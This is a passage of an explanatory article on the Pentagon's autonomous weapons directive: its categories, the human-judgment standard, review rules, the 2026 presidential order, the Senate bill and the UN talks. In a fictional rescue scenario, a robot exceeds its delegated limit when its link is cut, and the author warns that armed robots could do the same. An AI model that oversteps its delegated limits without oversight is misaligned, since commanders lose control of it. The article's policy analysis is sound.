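| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | Varies; software may do everything except choose the target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Software | Step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage |
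| Autonomous without supervision | Software | Possibly nothing |

An operator-supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon, even though a human is on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon may use software to find possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as an operator decides what to attack.

The operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but a general type of target doesn't count as a group. A missile that a commander sends to hit any of the six tanks in a certain column is semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it were allowed to hit any tank of the same model wherever it found one.

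A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. The Harpy arguably met the definition, which the Pentagon wrote about 20 years later.

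The directive does not apply to unarmed machines, cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It would therefore not cover a PackBot or a supply robot, even one that drove itself. It probably would not cover an attack drone that a pilot steers into its target through a fibre-optic cable either.

### Judgment rather than control

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that describes the term as flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

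A person can exercise judgment over the use of a weapon without controlling it manually. The Congressional Research Service explains human judgment as broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Suppose a commander checks that a stretch of desert has no civilian traffic, then sends a drone to attack any tank it finds there in the next half-hour. The commander never sees the tank but has judged the place, the time and the type of target. The Pentagon could find that appropriate in the desert but not on a road through a town.

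Directive 3000.09 defines weapons that can attack without a person approving each attack, and explains how to get permission to build them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who claimed in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is wrong if it means that a person must approve each attack. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, but that is also true of landmines, so it would not show that a person controls each attack.

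American practice may be stricter than Directive 3000.09 requires. Just Security said it knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, but the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who will determine it. The first complaint is fair, but the second is only partly right. The directive names the senior officials who must check the level of judgment for most autonomous weapons, but for weapons that skip senior review, it leaves the decision to the ordinary acquisition process, where the service that wants the weapon has much of the influence.

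Some of the directive's requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator before it continues. A weapon with no control link can't get that input, so it would have to break off.

### Testing, review and exemptions

The services must test both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must retest them after software changes. The controls must show trained operators what the machine is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.

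Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

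Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets (a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, for example)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
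- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some jammers.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, and report to them every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

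An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. A new radio frequency probably wouldn't require another review, but software that attacks a new type of target probably would. This could be a problem in a war like Ukraine's, where workshops modify robots as soon as they arrive. Waiting for three senior officials each time would slow an army's adaptation, and relying on waivers instead would remove much of the protection that reviews provide.

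The 2023 revision left this system largely intact. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision at the Pentagon, told reporters that it didn't change the approval requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision added a working group to gather the information senior officials need.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are or whether they have stopped any bad designs. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process.

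There is some reason to doubt how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by GAO, the congressional auditors, on military AI projects, including target recognition. Officials acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from the directive, but the directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

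### Three machines under the directive

The table applies the 2023 text to three kinds of machine, as if the American military were buying them.

| Machine | Category | Senior review | When a person judges the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed ground robot under teleoperation | Semi-autonomous at most | No | At each shot |
| Attack drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | No | When marking the target |
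| Attack drone that finds its own target and has no radio | Autonomous, unsupervised | Yes, twice | Only in general terms, before launch |

The armed robot SWORDS raises few questions about who selects the target. It lost the Army's confidence because it sometimes moved without a command, a kind of malfunction that the directive's testing rules could catch. But a robot with no targeting software may not count even as semi-autonomous, in which case ordinary safety rules would have to catch the problem.

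The directive lists terminal guidance among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may have. The drone stays in that category after a jammer cuts its link, even though the pilot can no longer call off the attack. If the software then follows the wrong vehicle, the weapon has failed but is still semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if its designers intended it to choose a new target whenever it lost the first.

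A drone like the one Ukraine tested in Crimea, which chooses its own targets without a radio link, would need both senior approvals because it attacks without human supervision. An American company could still build one if the officials were satisfied that limits on its search area and flying time, together with its ability to tell soldiers from civilians, left enough of the decision to the commander.

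The Russian Molniya that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify. Investigators believe an operator chose the station and the software chose the exact point to hit. If the whole station counts as the target, the drone could be semi-autonomous under American definitions and need no senior review. The category doesn't determine whether an attack is lawful, since the law of war applies to every weapon in the table.

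Some weapons can move between the semi-autonomous and autonomous categories without any change to their hardware. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can find, track and attack targets by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do but a semi-autonomous one by what it is "intended" to do, so such a drone arguably fits both definitions. If it has a mode intended for autonomous attack, it needs the senior review. If the military adds that mode through a software update, thousands of drones could change category at once, and commanders would need approval before using the mode.

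### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep the human-judgment standard or to drop it.

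One of its general demands, that AI systems be "controllable", could be stricter than the present directive. The White House defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. Once a drone without a radio has launched, nobody can monitor it. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by interpreting the demand as applying to the whole fleet, which would let it correct the software between missions.

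The order followed a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure no supplier can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. This settles who controls the software after purchase but leaves open how much judgment a person must exercise when using it.

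Critics feared that the update would weaken the directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. This seems premature, because the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy later in March. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would prevent a quick revision from shortening tests or limiting commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026).

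Horowitz was less worried. He and Nguyen wrote in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum showed more continuity than change and that officials had already expected an update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He helped write the existing rule, so he has some reason to think well of it. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that don't attack the wrong side, but that interest protects friendly troops better than foreign civilians.

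The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. It may have issued an update without announcing it, but it would still have to notify the defence committees.

### The Senate's attempt to make it law

A defense secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can change a law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would also require:

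- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would write the existing review process into law and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, so the committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

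The bill's requirements for intervention and manual control could matter more than its phrase about judgment. A strict reading would rule out a drone without a radio, which the 2023 directive allows with approval. The Pentagon might argue that a timer that ends the attack is enough. NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like in planning an attack, which would leave much of the old vagueness in place.

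Enforcement is another weakness. The draft gives the Pentagon's test office the job of ensuring that the weapons work against a realistic enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" came from Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe it as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force. The House committee's version requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets it decide the details.

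In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include such rules. Negotiators released a combined text of the whole bill on 8 December. The rules in the committee's draft would become law only if they survived the negotiations, both chambers passed the final bill, and the president signed it.

### Meaningful human control

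Many supporters of stricter international rules prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on earlier reviews to list four elements that most versions share: operators understand the weapon and the situation, they can intervene in time, the weapon behaves predictably, and a system of accountability covers the weapon's whole life.

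Directive 3000.09 already calls for training, reliability and some accountability. The main difference is that it doesn't require timely human intervention to be possible for every weapon. An operator can intervene in time with a teleoperated robot while its link works. The operator loses that ability with a terminally guided drone once a jammer cuts the link, and with a drone that searches without a radio as soon as it launches.

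The strongest objection to letting a weapon attack only while a person can stop it is that an enemy can then protect every target with a jammer. Hepworth and colleagues add that constant supervision gives the enemy another link to attack and sacrifices the speed that makes armies want autonomy.

Supporters can reply that people may also exercise control beforehand, by limiting the place, time and type of target tightly enough to predict what the weapon will do. This is hard on a road that civilians use, where supporters would have to accept that some attacks should fail.

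The ability to intervene isn't enough. In Uruzgan, the ground commander could have stopped the attack but misunderstood who was in the convoy. This is a reason to prefer meaningful human control to a mere right of veto, because meaningful control also includes understanding.

Governments have mostly settled on looser phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while British doctrine combines "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human involvement". The word "appropriate" lets countries agree on a standard while disagreeing about a particular weapon.

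### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command. They would extend mission command from human subordinates to robots. A person would remain responsible for the mission, and the robot would decide how to carry it out within limits that engineers had tested and certified.

They explain the idea through a fictional rescue:

1. A commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes: fast but exposed, partly covered, and well hidden but slow.
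2. The commander picks the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The robot must report if it becomes too easy to detect, or if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time.
3. The robot starts raising dust and slows down. This adds 2 to 3 percent, so it decides by itself.
4. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7 percent. The robot reports this, but the message doesn't get through.
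5. The robot takes the detour anyway, because the purpose is to save the soldier. The commander approves it once contact returns.

A teleoperated robot would have stopped at step 4, and the soldier might have died. But the story also illustrates the best objection to the proposal, which is that the robot exceeded its delegated limit when nobody could object. That is sensible for a detour, but an armed robot that relaxed its limits on force whenever a jammer cut its link would be very dangerous, and an enemy could cause this deliberately.

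One answer is to make some limits flexible and others absolute. Human soldiers already have rules that no subordinate may set aside, however urgent the mission. A robot could likewise choose its own road but never extend the area in which it may fire. This is a good answer if engineers can turn the commander's purpose and limits into instructions that the robot follows reliably. Hepworth and colleagues treat that work as unfinished and acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's understanding.

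Hepworth and colleagues offer weak evidence that machines are ready for mission command. A 2020 assessment was mixed on whether robots could handle shared understanding, a commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to yes, with some qualifications, based on the rescue story. But they invented the robot in that story, so the story can show what mission command for machines would look like, not that any machine can do it. They still answer no on mutual trust, because the robot cannot trust its commander.

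Under this scheme, the officer who gave the order remains accountable for the robot's actions, as for those of human subordinates. But an officer can question a sergeant about a bad decision and judge from experience whether to trust that sergeant again. For the comparison to hold, commanders would need long training with the robot and records of why it made its choices.

### Changing the definitions

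CSIS would keep the directive's test but apply it to software as well as weapons. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including a program that directs other machines. If a successor to Delta or Maven chose a truck and sent a simple drone to hit it, the program would need the senior review even though the drone had made no decision.

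This could cover far too much. CSIS also writes that the directive would then apply to any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction. That might include a program that plans fuel deliveries for bombers. Battle-management software also changes often, and a senior review of every important change could delay useful repairs.

The narrower definition resolves most of this, because a fuel planner doesn't select targets and today's Delta and Maven leave that decision to people. But it would also exclude software that proposes a hundred targets an hour to an officer who approves nearly all of them. The officer would still be in the loop but, with 36 seconds for each target, would have little time for judgment. To cover such software, the directive would need both a wider definition and a rule about the quality of human approval.

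Just Security recommends smaller changes, starting with the term "specific target group". Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds a formation of tanks and a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack it, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives 20 minutes later. The term does not make clear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

At 30 km/h, a tank could travel 10 kilometres in those 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Unless the drones can recognise those particular tanks, they are now looking for tanks in general. Under the directive, a general type of target is not a specific group, so the swarm should probably count as autonomous.

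The Pentagon could make the rule clearer for designers by publishing worked examples for different weapons. A single limit on how far and how long a weapon may search would also be clearer, but it would be arbitrary, since ships in open water are easier to follow than tanks in a forest.

This fix seems small but would affect many weapons, because the same line determines which ones need the senior review. It would not cover command software, although Just Security has also called on the Pentagon to explain where AI systems that plan and carry out attacks would fit. The Pentagon could clarify target groups now and extend the directive to command software before it starts choosing targets by itself.

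### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. A formal group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States opposes a ban and argues that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian deaths.

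The UN had set 2026 as the target year for a binding agreement against fully autonomous weapons. Hepworth and colleagues report that the experts' language has instead moved from meaningful human control towards "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording is closer to that of the American directive, though it keeps the word "control".

The group met in Geneva in March 2026, but by late July the talks had produced no binding agreement. Just Security blames this partly on disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is. The group also works by consensus, so a government that wants to keep such weapons can block a ban even if most others support it.
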